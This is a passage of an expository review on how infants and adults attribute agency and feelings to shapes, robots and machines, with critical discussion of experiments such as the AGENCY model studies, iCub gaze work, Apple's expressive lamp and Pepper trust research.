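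If the bias is real, it is unclear whether infants learn it from everyday experience. Hamlin and Baron point out that infants mostly meet agents who feed, change and comfort them, which should teach them to associate agents with good outcomes. But caregivers also take things away, stop babies reaching for things and put them to bed. Babies might notice these interventions more than routine help, and so learn to associate agents with bad outcomes.

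### Inborn concepts, practice and simpler explanations

Some researchers think that infants are born with a concept of an agent, or at least with a system that identifies agents from certain cues. If so, infants should attribute goals to unfamiliar objects that show these cues, and to actions they cannot yet perform. The results with self-moving boxes fit this prediction. But the youngest infants in these experiments had already watched people for about three months, so they could have learned what goal-directed action looks like.

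Another view is that infants understand other people's goals through their own actions. If so, infants should understand an action better once they can do it, and practice should help more than watching. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment in which three-month-olds, who can barely grasp, wore mittens that stuck to toys. After some practice, they expected a person in the same mittens to keep reaching for the same toy. Infants without that practice did not expect this, even if they had watched others use the mittens.

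Natural development shows a similar pattern. Six-, 8- and 10-month-olds all used the shape of a hand preparing for a whole-hand grasp to anticipate which ball it would take. Only the 8- and 10-month-olds did this when the hand was preparing for a pincer grip, which infants usually start to use at around eight months. Ten-month-olds understood someone using a cane to get a toy only if they had used a cane themselves.

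Some supporters of this view think mirror neurons provide the mechanism. These cells are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it, so they could match what an infant sees to something the infant can do. But infants attribute goals to a box that slides round a wall, even though it has no arms to match with their own, and to human movements that are physically impossible. *Goal representation in the infant brain* found that a parietal region represented the goals of actions that infants could not perform.

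In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) tested three-month-olds who could not yet reach for objects. The infants did not initially expect a person to reach for a particular object rather than a particular place. They inferred that her goal was the object after seeing her reach for it in different places, and that her goal was the place after seeing her reach there whatever object was there. They did not make these inferences when her movements were passive. Practice with mittens may therefore help infants because it shows them what reaching is usually for, not because they need to have reached themselves.

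Robson and Kuhlmeier describe a model in which infants first identify a goal from cues outside the motor system, and then use the motor system to predict how the agent will reach it. Practice would improve the prediction, even if the infant's own movement did not exactly match the one it was watching. The model could explain why skill affects how well infants anticipate a grasp, and why they can still attribute a goal to a box.

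According to low-level explanations, infants respond to features such as contact, novelty or bouncing, and don't need to understand goals. If so, they should respond the same way whenever those features are present, whether or not the movement has a goal. The jumping circle is difficult to explain this way, because both groups saw the same jump and only the position of the block differed. Csibra's box is also difficult, because infants who had seen two detours should have found another detour more familiar than a direct path. Another low-level explanation could be that infants learn which paths usually go with which obstacles. But if that knowledge also lets them predict how an unfamiliar shape will move around a new obstacle, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the teleological stance, which doesn't require infants to attribute mental states either.

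## From seeing an agent to attributing feelings

An infant can expect a circle to take the shortest path to its goal without supposing that the circle feels anything. Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011), in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, proposed that adults find it harder to see something as an agent without also attributing feelings to it. On their AGENCY model, something that looks like an agent also tends to seem able to feel, at least briefly.

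The model has four steps. A person notices a simple feature, such as eyes, a distinctive way of moving, or behaviour that responds to others. A fast, automatic process then classifies the thing as an agent. This classification inclines the person to attribute conscious states to it, such as pain or anger. The person may then reject this idea on reflection, as most viewers of Heider and Simmel's film would if someone asked whether a triangle can really be angry.

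Arico and colleagues, like infant researchers, use "agent" in an undemanding sense. In *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, Adleberg (2013) takes it to mean something that can respond to its surroundings and cause its own actions.

Adleberg separates the model into two claims. The sufficiency thesis is that classifying something as an agent is enough to incline people to think it conscious. The necessity thesis is that people will not be so inclined unless they classify it as an agent. For example, people don't usually think a potted plant is conscious, but if it moved towards a watering can, they might begin to wonder. Arico and colleagues say only that both patterns typically hold, so a single exception would not refute them.

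### Two seconds to answer

Arico and colleagues tested the model by showing people 120 pairs, each made up of an entity and a property, and giving them two seconds to accept or reject each pair. The entities were mammals, birds, insects, plants, artefacts, vehicles, and natural objects that either move or stay still. The properties included feeling pain, happiness, anger and pride, as well as hunting, being alive, being made of metal and being white.

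The researchers combined the answers about pain, happiness and anger and compared four of the groups. According to Adleberg, people attributed these feelings to insects in 70% of trials, to plants in 10%, and to vehicles and moving natural objects in 6% each. People also took longer to deny that insects had feelings than to deny that vehicles or moving natural objects did. Arico and colleagues had predicted this delay because, on their account, an insect triggers an inclination to attribute feelings, and a person who thinks insects feel nothing needs time to overcome it.

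A simpler explanation for the delay is that people are slow to answer any question they are unsure about, and whether insects feel pain is a difficult question. Since most answers about insects were "yes", the denials may have come largely from people who were undecided. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, report that denials were also slower for plants. This is a problem for the model because plants have no eyes and rarely move in a way that people can see.

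The experiment also has the problem of comparing kinds of things instead of adding or removing a cue. Insects have eyes and move in distinctive ways, but they also eat, have nervous systems and are animals. Participants could have accepted that a beetle feels pain because they knew it was an animal. The low figure for plants shows that being alive was not enough, but it doesn't separate the effect of eyes and movement from the effect of everything else people know about animals.

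It is also unclear whether participants saw any cues. Adleberg describes the entities as words, while Björnsson and Shepherd describe them as pictures. A word has no eyes, and even a picture does not move or respond. The test therefore measured participants' associations with kinds of things that usually have these features, not their reactions to the features themselves.

In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner ran four studies with people, animals, robots and animations that moved at different speeds. Participants were more likely to attribute mental states, including consciousness, to things that moved at about natural human speed than to things that moved faster or slower. Participants' knowledge of what kind of thing they were watching can't easily explain an effect of speed. But something that moves at a human pace may seem more like a person in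 general, so the result does not show that people first saw an agent and then inferred consciousness.

When Hietanen and colleagues removed the eyes from pictures of robots, ratings of the robots' agency and experience both fell. Eyes could affect each rating separately, so the study leaves open whether seeing an agent leads people to attribute feelings to it.

### Why people deny that robots have feelings

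Many robots have camera eyes, move by themselves and respond to people, yet most people say that robots feel nothing. Fiala, Arico and Nichols argue in *You, Robot* (2014) that people think about robots with the same two processes they use for everything else. A fast process, the "low road", classifies the robot as an agent and inclines people to attribute mental states to it. A slower process, the "high road", draws on general beliefs. They point out that everyone in their culture has heard that robots have no feelings, so people who stop to think about whether robots have feelings will usually say no.

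Their experiment used a story about Jimmy, a simple robot from earlier work by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery. Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, and correctly moves a box of a particular colour when told to. Sytsma and Machery had found that people without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain.

Fiala and colleagues suspected that people had said "saw" only because they had no other way to report that the robot had processed information about colour. So they let participants choose as many descriptions as they liked, including "detected green", "saw green" and "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 people chose "saw green" for the robot, Jimmy, compared with 16 of 28 for Timmy, an ordinary student who did the same task. Fiala and colleagues concluded that reflection makes people reluctant to attribute mental states to robots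 in general.

In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma objects that this conclusion doesn't follow from the common belief that robots lack pain and emotion. On reflection, that belief should lead people to deny that robots feel pain or emotion, not that they see. He also points out that only half the participants chose "detected green" for Timmy, although a normal person who picks out a green box must have detected its colour. The list of answers apparently discouraged people from choosing some true ones.

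When Sytsma repeated the experiment with a blue box and 90 participants, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue, compared with 67.5% for Timmy. He then changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", to match the other answers, and slightly more than half said that Jimmy saw the blue box. Whether people say that a robot sees evidently depends on small differences in wording.

More reflection does not seem to make people less willing to say that Jimmy saw blue, either. Sytsma describes a study in which he and Machery gave participants three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, like the one about machines making widgets. Scores on the puzzles did not correlate with answers about Jimmy. Most people who had solved at least one puzzle beforehand still said that he saw blue. So did most people when the story was hard to read, which tends to make readers think more carefully.

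These results count against the idea that reflection makes people deny that robots have any mental states, but not against the AGENCY model. As Sytsma accepts, the model describes a quick inclination, and his participants had time to think. The results do show that the model needs better evidence on robots. If any "yes" can count as the inclination and any "no" as the override, no questionnaire could refute the model. A time limit would make its prediction more definite. People given two seconds to answer should attribute pain to a robot like Jimmy more often than people given a minute.

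Złotowski, Bartneck and colleagues separately measured people's quick (implicit) and considered (explicit) reactions to robots. They found that people's tendency to treat machines socially, as if they were people, was related to implicit but not explicit attribution of human qualities. This fits a two-process theory, but it doesn't show that people attribute feelings to robots even in their quick reactions, because someone can be polite to a machine without any inclination to think it suffers.

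### Whether feelings need a body

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz proposed instead that people attribute beliefs and intentions to anything that functions in the right way, but attribute feelings only to things with the right physical make-up. They asked people to rate sentences about a fictional company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.6, but "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain" averaged 2.7. A sentence saying that Acme regretted its decision averaged 6.1, while one saying that it was "feeling regret" averaged 2.8.

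Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have the concept philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state such as pain. On their account, people think that a company can regret a decision but that it feels nothing when it does.

Some of the difference may have come from the wording. The sentences without "feeling" said what the company regretted or was upset about, while those with "feeling" said only that Acme was "feeling regret" or "feeling upset". "Acme is feeling regret" might sound odd partly because it gives no reason for the regret.

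Sytsma and Machery offer another explanation in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*: people associate feelings with behaviour that a company cannot produce, such as smiling, laughing or wincing. In their study, students gave an average rating of 6.7 to the sentence that Acme was building a new factory and 1.2 to the sentence that it was eating a burrito with hot sauce. People don't need a concept of consciousness to see this difference, so Sytsma and Machery conclude that researchers testing for the concept must compare things that behave and function in the same way.

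Their data offer weak evidence that behaviour matters. Fifty-one students also rated Knobe and Prinz's original sentences, giving 4.0 to Acme "experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising" but only 1.6 to Acme feeling excruciating pain. Both sentences describe conscious states, but an urge to advertise leads to something a company can do. However, Knobe and Prinz's own participants had rated the urge at 2.5, below the pain, so this evidence is not reliable.

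People seem willing to attribute feelings to things without a human body. Knobe and Prinz also described a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. The chair could think, plan, make requests, and complain when people carried them out badly. When asked whether it could feel happy or sad, people gave an average answer of 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Knobe and Prinz inferred that people resist attributing feelings to things made up of other agents, but not to everything physically unlike a human.

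The chair also fits the AGENCY model, because it interacts with people and acts on its own. But participants had read that it had a mind, so they had little need to infer one from its behaviour. In *Thinking things and feeling things*, Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) question the supposed divide between thoughts and feelings more generally, and examine the experiments that rely on how natural such sentences sound.

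### Whether people group feelings as philosophers do

In the AGENCY model, pain, happiness and anger are examples of conscious states. Sytsma and Machery used their results about Jimmy to argue that ordinary people do not have a category of conscious states. Philosophers regard both seeing red and feeling pain as phenomenally conscious, but people attributed only seeing red to the robot. Sytsma and Machery first suggested that people instead separate states that are pleasant or unpleasant from states that are neither. Sytsma has since doubted this explanation.

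Vocabulary is a further difficulty. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, argues that English has no everyday word for what philosophers mean by "consciousness". When people say that a boxer was knocked unconscious, they mean that he was no longer awake and responsive. In a large collection of conversations with children, Reuter found 4,348 uses of "hurt" and one of "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story aloud. Some people who are asked in a survey whether a robot is conscious may therefore think the question is whether it is switched on.

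People may also use the word "pain" differently than researchers assume. Reuter describes a study in which people read about wounded soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over. About 70% said that a soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it. Reuter and Sytsma think that most people regard pain as something located in the body. If so, people may deny that a robot has pain because they think pain cannot occur in metal, whatever they think about the robot's mind. Other researchers have found that people's views on pain depend heavily on context, so people may not consistently think of pain this way.

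The AGENCY model does not depend on a general concept of consciousness. Its supporters could say that seeing something as an agent inclines people to attribute pain, anger and happiness to it as separate states. But the evidence would then support a claim about those three states, not yet about consciousness as a whole.

### Agents without feelings

The survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner seems to contradict the model. If seeing something as an agent leads people to think it feels, scores for agency and experience should rise together. But respondents scored God high on agency and low on experience, while frogs scored low on agency and much higher on experience.

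Arico and colleagues reply that the survey measured a much more demanding kind of agency than theirs, which does not require planning or self-control. This is a good answer for the frog, which has eyes and jumps by itself. Adleberg adds that the survey's short description of God may have made people think of planning and morality without giving the cues that lead them to classify something as an agent. She suggests that people would attribute more feeling to God if they watched a film in which God moved and reacted to events.

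Robots are harder to explain this way because they often do show the cues. Adleberg suggests that people override the inclination because they know robots are machines. She imagines meeting R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, in a coffee shop. She would feel drawn to treat it as an agent but would conclude that it had no feelings because she knew it was a robot. She thinks a barista who had never heard of robots would take it to be conscious. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on such a person. The survey respondents saw only pictures and descriptions, so their answers can't show whether they had an inclination to override.

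### Determinism and a conscious humanoid

Björnsson and Shepherd tested whether changing how an agent makes decisions would change what people said about its consciousness. Participants read about a machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. In one version, the machine was deterministic, so the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour. In the other, the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the machine probably had a conscious mental life.

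| Study | Mean for deterministic machine | Mean for indeterministic machine |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Second | 2.71 | 3.98 |
| Third | 3.08 | 3.71 |

The difference was significant each time, but much smaller in the third study than in the first. The second study removed a reference to conscious decisions from the question, since people might have objected only to that part. Determinism made people more confident that the machine was not conscious, but indeterminism did not persuade them that it was, since the averages for the indeterministic version stayed near or below the neutral point of 4.

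Other participants read that scientists could or could not predict and control the machine's behaviour. This had no significant effect on ratings of consciousness, although Björnsson and Shepherd had expected one. They suggest that describing the machine as predictable and controllable may have been a weaker way of reducing its apparent agency.

In the third study, people also rated whether the machine had free will, made choices, was morally responsible and knew right from wrong. Björnsson and Shepherd compared many statistical models of how these answers might influence one another. Models in which determinism lowered ratings of consciousness by lowering one or more of the other ratings did only modestly better than models in which it lowered them directly. The researchers could not tell from the models which of the other ratings mattered.

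Seeing an agent as conscious may also lead people to attribute free will to it. In earlier experiments by Shepherd, people attributed free will and moral responsibility to an agent when conscious processes produced its behaviour, and mostly did not when unconscious processes produced it. If people think free choices are conscious choices, learning whether a choice was conscious will change what they say about whether it was free, and vice versa.

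Björnsson and Shepherd see their results as support for the AGENCY model. The results show that people connect agency with consciousness when they have time to think. But free will and moral responsibility belong to the demanding kind of agency that Arico and colleagues set aside in their reply to Gray and colleagues. The humanoid also behaved almost exactly like a human in every version, so the cues the model relies on did not change. And a machine that does exactly the same thing every time may seem simple and rigid, which could lead people to give its mind lower ratings without thinking about free will at all.

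### When people know how it works

Adleberg argues that people can stop seeing a system as conscious when they are given a mechanistic explanation of it, by which she means one that accounts for the system's behaviour by what its parts do. If people classify something as an agent when they can't see what causes its behaviour, such an explanation removes their reason for doing so. On the AGENCY model, they should then also lose the inclination to attribute feelings to it.

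Adleberg applies this to famous thought experiments about the mind. Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Ned Block imagined the people of China together carrying out the functions of a mind. Most readers feel that such systems could not be conscious, and philosophers have used that reaction as evidence against theories that imply they would be. Adleberg thinks the reaction comes from the way the stories are told, and she argues that readers should not trust it because any system can be described in terms of its parts.

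Part of Adleberg's evidence is Heider and Simmel's film, which she takes to show that people are inclined to see even moving shapes as agents. Two later studies concern mechanistic explanations more directly. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2007) found that people attributed less free will and moral responsibility to characters whose behaviour was described in terms of brain processes than to those whose behaviour was described in terms of thoughts, desires and plans. Anthony Jack and colleagues scanned people's brains while they reasoned about either mental states or physical mechanisms, such as whether a flare fired from a moving snowmobile would land in front of it. Each task increased activity in one brain network and reduced it in the network that the other task activated. Adleberg infers that thinking about mechanisms makes it harder to think about minds at the same time.

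None of this evidence shows that a mechanistic description makes people attribute fewer feelings, as her argument requires. People may think that brain chemistry excuses someone's behaviour without doubting that the person feels pain. The brain scans show a conflict between two tasks, but people can switch between them, as when a doctor explains how a nerve carries a pain signal and then asks the patient how much it hurts.

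Unlike people and animals, a mill also has no eyes and does not move towards anything, and a nation has no single body. Readers of the thought experiments might therefore fail to see an agent even if the parts were not explained. Some readers may also think that consciousness is not physical, which would give them a reason, unrelated to missing cues, to deny it to a collection of parts. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), people generally attributed physical properties to digestion but were divided about consciousness.

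Adleberg is right that describing a system's parts doesn't change whether it is conscious, but learning about the parts can still help us judge whether it is. If a bird in a garden turns out to be clockwork, we have good reason to doubt that it feels pain, because its movements don't have the cause they have in living birds. So although an explanation can suppress a correct impression that something has feelings, it can also correct a mistaken one.

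### Isolating the step

The studies on speed and on robots' eyes suggest that simple cues can raise ratings of mind, and the determinism studies suggest that people connect agency with consciousness. None of them shows that a cue leads people to attribute feelings by first making them see an agent. To test that, an experimenter would have to change whether people see something as an agent without changing the thing itself.

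Tremoulet and Feldman's paddle displays offer a way to do this. A dot turns sharply on an empty screen, or makes the same turn where a paddle seems to have knocked it off course. People rated the dot as less alive when the paddle was there. An experimenter could give participants two seconds to say whether the dot is trying to get somewhere and whether it could feel pain, along with an irrelevant question such as whether it is white. If the AGENCY model is right, the paddle should reduce "yes" answers about both trying and pain, and leave answers about colour unchanged. Other participants, given unlimited time, should deny pain in both displays.

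One more display would be necessary, because the dot without a paddle looks both more alive and more like an agent. It could show a shape that grows and branches like a plant but does not head for anything. If people attributed pain to this shape as quickly and as often as to the turning dot, looking alive would be enough to explain their answers, without assuming that they classified the dot as an agent.

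## Robots with eyes and expressive movement

Programmers can change how a robot's eyes and joints move, one setting at a time, without changing its body. Researchers can therefore use robots to test cues that still pictures can't show, such as how quickly the eyes move. In most of these studies, researchers ask people to rate the robot, and in some they also record how people behave in front of it. Very few researchers ask what people believe about the robot on reflection, which may be quite different from what their ratings or behavior suggest.

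### How a robot's gaze works

iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot developed in Italy, can turn its eyes without turning its head. To make it look somewhere, a programmer specifies three angles: how far to the side, how far up or down, and how far the two eyes turn towards each other, as human eyes do for a near object. Other settings control how long the eyes take to get there and how long they rest before moving again.

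Ghiglino, Willemse and colleagues (2020), in *At first sight*, based some of these times on human eyes, which take longer over larger turns. They estimated the time as follows:

time in milliseconds = 37 + 2.7 × angle in degrees

A 60° turn should therefore take about 199 milliseconds. iCub's motors are too slow to match human eyes on small turns, so the researchers used 60° throughout. They filmed iCub's eyes moving between two points for ten seconds, in nine versions that combined three movement timings with three rest timings. Thirty-four people rated how humanlike each version looked, from 0 to 5.

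| Timing | Eye movement | Mean rating | Rest | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 200 ms | 2.08 | 300 ms | 2.02 |
| Varied, human range | 100–300 ms | 2.12 | 200–400 ms | 2.08 |
| Varied, slow | 300–500 ms | 2.25 | 400–600 ms | 2.35 |

People rated the slow timings as significantly more humanlike, although the largest difference was only a third of a point. Slowness is a better-supported explanation than variation in timing, which Ghiglino and colleagues also credit, because variation made no significant difference at human speeds and they didn't test slow movements with fixed timing. Fast eye movements may have looked unnatural even at a realistic speed because a person shifting their gaze by 60° would normally turn their head as well.

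Each film ended with iCub making the same head turn, and an eye tracker recorded whether people looked in that direction. They did so in 39.6% of trials after slow eye movements and in 35.7% after either of the other timings, which fits the ratings. But people looked at the eye region for longer at a time when iCub's eyes moved at varied human speeds (460 milliseconds) than when they moved slowly (428 milliseconds), which does not fit the ratings. Ghiglino and colleagues interpret the longer looks as greater engagement, though people may just need more time to make out faster movements. Ratings of human-likeness are therefore not enough to predict how people will look at a robot.

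### Before and after meeting iCub

A robot can look humanlike without seeming to want or think anything. The InStance Test measures more directly whether people see a robot as having a mind. It shows pictures of the robot iCub in various situations, each with a mental and a mechanical description. In one example, iCub either "pretends to be gardener" or adjusts its force to an object's weight. People move a slider towards the description they prefer, from 0 for fully mechanical to 100 for fully mental.

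Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021), in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, gave this test to 34 people after they watched iCub apparently playing solitaire. In one version, iCub reproduced head and eye movements recorded from a person, while in the other it repeated a single pattern. The type of movement made no overall difference to average scores, which were 43.44 after the humanlike movements and 43.80 after the repetitive ones.

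When the researchers sorted every answer into "mental" or "mechanical" and analysed only the 21 people who leaned clearly one way, these people did choose mental descriptions more often after the humanlike movements. This is weaker evidence than the overall comparison because it leaves out participants and reduces each answer to one of two categories. However, everyone saw both versions, and Marchesi and colleagues point out that seeing the first may have affected answers after the second.

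Spending time with a robot may matter more than watching it. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2021) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience*. The experiments involved 119 people in total, according to Eurasia Review's *Human-Like Robots May Be Perceived As Having Mental States*. In the first two, researchers remotely controlled the robot iCub as it greeted each participant, introduced itself and asked their name. Cameras in its eyes let it recognise the participant's face and keep eye contact. iCub and the participant then watched three short documentaries, and iCub made noises and looked sad, happy or awestruck in response to them.

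In the third experiment, the researchers switched off the eye cameras, so iCub could not keep eye contact. It spoke only recorded sentences about its calibration and responded to the films with a beep and repetitive movements.

Before and after the session, participants chose between mechanical and intentional explanations of iCub's behaviour, such as that it "grasped the closest object" or "was fascinated by tool use". They chose intentional explanations more often after meeting the sociable robot, but not after meeting the machine-like one, so the increase is unlikely to come from taking the test twice or just sitting beside a humanoid robot. Eurasia Review gives no scores, so the increase could be small.

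The experiments don't show how much eye contact contributed, because the sociable robot also talked and reacted to the films. It is also unclear whether participants' choices reflect what they believed about the robot. A person who has just seen iCub look sad at a film might choose "fascinated" because it suits the character the robot was playing. Eurasia Review goes further and says people believe the robot has thoughts and emotions. The preprint's title also refers to believing that one is sharing an experience with the robot. The researchers could have tested for such beliefs by asking participants afterwards what they thought happened inside iCub during a film, and giving them time to answer.

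Working with a robot may have a similar effect. In *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub* (Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2022), people and iCub did different parts of a task that involved tracking and detecting targets. Afterwards, participants were more likely to see the robot as intentional. *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention*, a later study by Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues, connected seeing a robot as intentional with how people direct their attention during an interaction, which would mean the stance involves more than how people describe the robot.

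### A lamp, a ball and an arm

A robot doesn't need a face to seem attentive. Researchers at Apple built a desk lamp on a jointed arm, with a light, a projector and a camera in its head. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, describe the value of its movements as a sum:

total value = F + γE

F measures whether the lamp reaches its goal, such as lighting a book. E measures how expressive its movements are along the way, such as turning towards the book before moving to it. The number γ sets how much expression counts, so when γ is 0 only the goal matters. A robot could calculate the movements with the highest total, but for the experiment a team of researchers and animators designed the lamp's movements by hand.

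Twenty-one people recruited within the organisation watched videos of the lamp doing six tasks, each in a functional and an expressive version. In one task, a user told the lamp to move somewhere beyond its reach. The functional lamp moved as far as it could and reported the error. The expressive lamp hesitated, stretched as if making an effort, looked back at the user and shook its head before speaking.

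Participants rated the lamp from 0 to 100 on six scales, including intelligence, human-likeness and how willing they would be to interact with it. The expressive version averaged 56.16 and the functional version 28.77. The expressive version scored significantly higher on every scale when the lamp played music, chatted or reminded someone to drink water. When the lamp lit a photograph, projected instructions or failed to reach a target, the two versions did not differ significantly on intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact. One participant warned that users might become impatient if the lamp put expression before speed.

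The overall difference reflects what the lamps did as well as how they moved. In the music task, the functional lamp stayed still while the expressive one danced. In the water task, only the expressive lamp pushed the cup towards the user, which also made it more helpful. The significance test appears to treat about 750 ratings of each version as independent, although they came from 21 people, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

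Many participants compared the expressive lamp to a puppy or a child. One complained that the functional lamp "does not seem to care" whether the user drinks the water, and another thought even the functional version "seemed to struggle" to reach its target. These comments describe how the lamp seemed, and the participants might well have agreed, if asked, with Hu and colleagues' statement that robots do not experience emotions as humans do. The lamp also has something like a gaze, since its designers treated the light and camera as metaphorical eyes and many of its expressive movements were glances.

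*MOFU* (Mogi, Saito and Nakata, 2025) describes a robot that is a furry ball on wheels with no head. A single motor makes it swell from about 21 to 28 centimetres high and shrink again. In an online study, 498 valid participants each watched one 20-second video and rated how alive the robot seemed on six items, from 1 to 5.

Some 210 of them saw a single robot that stayed in one place. They rated it as more alive when it swelled and shrank, whether or not it also turned. Turning raised the ratings only when the robot stayed the same size. Another 81 people, fewer than the planned minimum of 128, saw it travel across the floor. Their average rating was 3.158 when it changed size and 2.618 when it did not, but the robot also rotated as it changed size, so the difference may not be due to the size change alone.

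MOFU is an example of a robot that can seem alive without an obvious goal. In the stationary videos, it repeated the same six-second cycle, somewhat like slow breathing, and did not react to anything. People rated how alive it seemed, so higher scores aren't evidence that they thought it had aims or feelings. Mogi and colleagues didn't test MOFU without its fur cover, which may also have made it seem more alive. Showing two robots together did not raise the ratings significantly, perhaps because the robots didn't react to each other.

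A robot arm looks less like an animal than MOFU does, but the timing of its movements might still suggest a purpose. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, studied this with a board game in which players want to protect some of their pieces and have others captured. They divided each move into six phases and changed the arm's speed or pause in one phase at a time, without changing its path.

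Ten people watched the arm both in person and on video. In person, they rated it as more alive when it withdrew quickly after placing the piece, and as more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting the piece. Neither effect was significant on video. The researchers conclude that people respond more strongly to such cues when the robot is physically present.

That may be true, but this experiment provides little evidence for it. Six changes in timing and seven ratings give 42 comparisons in each setting, so about two should pass the usual significance threshold by chance, and two did in person. The possible effect of video still matters because the studies of iCub's eye movements, the lamp and MOFU all relied on video.

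Tashiro and colleagues also asked eight people to move a piece as if they wanted an opponent to capture it, and most of them paused longer before lifting it. When the robot arm made the same pause, viewers rated it more intelligent but no more eager to lose the piece. Copying a human movement may therefore make a robot seem thoughtful without conveying what the person meant.

### Robots that seem to feel too much

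In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described the "uncanny valley", the eeriness of robots that look almost human. Schein and Gray (2015) argue in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* that these robots are unsettling because they seem able to feel. People expect a machine to plan and act, but not to feel pain or fear.

In experiments published in 2012, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people who were more unsettled by a humanlike robot than by a mechanical one also thought it more capable of feeling. The robot's appearance could have caused both reactions, so they also varied only what they told people about a machine. A machine described as feeling hunger and fear unnerved people more than an ordinary computer or a machine described as able to plan and control itself. A description of a man who felt no pain, pleasure or fear also unsettled people. People seem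 to be unsettled when a thing's apparent feelings don't match what they expect of it.

Schein and Gray tested the role of eyes by showing each of 110 people one version of a man's photograph, either normal, with the nose cut out, or with the eyes cut out. People found the eyeless man more unsettling and thought him less likely to be able to feel pain and fear. Ratings of the noseless man did not differ significantly from those of the normal one, so a missing feature alone was not enough to produce the effect.

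In the researchers' statistical model, ratings of feeling accounted for about a third of the effect of missing eyes on how unsettling the man seemed. But this result doesn't establish which reaction came first. People disgusted by a mutilated face may be more willing to deny that the person feels anything. The rest of the effect could arise because people simply dislike seeing something wrong with a person's eyes. Schein and Gray cite an earlier study in which blends of real and artificial faces became uncanny when their eyes were abnormal.

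Their theory also implies that normal eyes could make a robot more unsettling, since eyes suggest that it can feel. The earlier pictures of robots with and without eyes could help test this, because eyes raised ratings of experience. Responses to Apple's lamp are harder to explain with this theory. People enjoyed the version that seemed excited or sad, and one person called the functional version "kinda creepy" because it barely moved and seemed to stare.

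Viewers could enjoy the lamp's excitement as a performance, as they would in a cartoon, but the machine in Gray and Wegner's experiment was described as really feeling fear. People may therefore have taken only the machine's feeling to be real. If so, people may be comfortable with a robot that appears to have feelings, and become uneasy only when they have to consider that it might really have them.

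### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Expressive movement may also change how people react when a robot makes mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues tested this with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026). According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours talking and making decisions with Pepper. For some of the men, the robot made eye contact, nodded and gestured, while for the others it said the same kinds of things but stayed motionless.

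Pepper behaved well at first but later interrupted people, wandered off the subject and argued illogically. The researchers recorded how much people said they trusted it and how often they followed its advice. They also measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in participants' saliva, and used a forehead sensor to track oxygen levels in the front of the brain.

Accounts of the results differ on whether expressiveness affected the loss of trust. George Mason University reports that trust fell faster and further when the robot was expressive. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), who worked on the study, write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors reduced both trust and influence whether or not Pepper was expressive. They say that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded.

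Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* suggests how these accounts might fit together. People reported less trust in both versions of the robot, but this loss of trust carried over into their behaviour only with the expressive one. humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* similarly reports that trust in the expressive robot predicted what people did next, while trust in the motionless one did not. Trust and behaviour were therefore more closely connected with the expressive robot, but this doesn't show that it lost more trust overall.

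When the expressive robot made errors, activity increased in parts of the brain that people use to reason about other minds and to monitor broken rules. Higher oxytocin was also linked to lower trust, which is surprising for a hormone associated with bonding. George Mason University compares the reaction to a social betrayal, but a robot that nods and makes eye contact while talking nonsense is also puzzling, and people may use the same parts of the brain to work out what it is doing without believing that it has let them down.

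humanoid.guide adds that the brain findings came from exploratory analyses, so they need confirmation. Pepper also made its errors in a later part of the interaction, when participants might have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues checked whether the order mattered and found only small support for the same pattern.

### Companion robots now

Designers of companion robots combine many of these cues. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) describes the Familiar, a furry robot with no screen. Its makers, who expect to start selling it in 2027, say it will learn the routines and moods of the people it lives with, nuzzle them when they are stressed, and come over when they have been sitting still for too long. It therefore relies more on fur, approach and responses to people's behavior than on speech.

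Banino writes that the Familiar "learns how to care", but the makers' description supports only the claim that it learns when to act as a caring animal would. People can become attached even to a robot without fur or a face. Banino notes that some owners name their robot vacuum cleaners and mourn them when they stop working. Mourning is a stronger reaction than a high rating on a questionnaire, but people also grieve for lost wedding rings and old cars without thinking that these had feelings.

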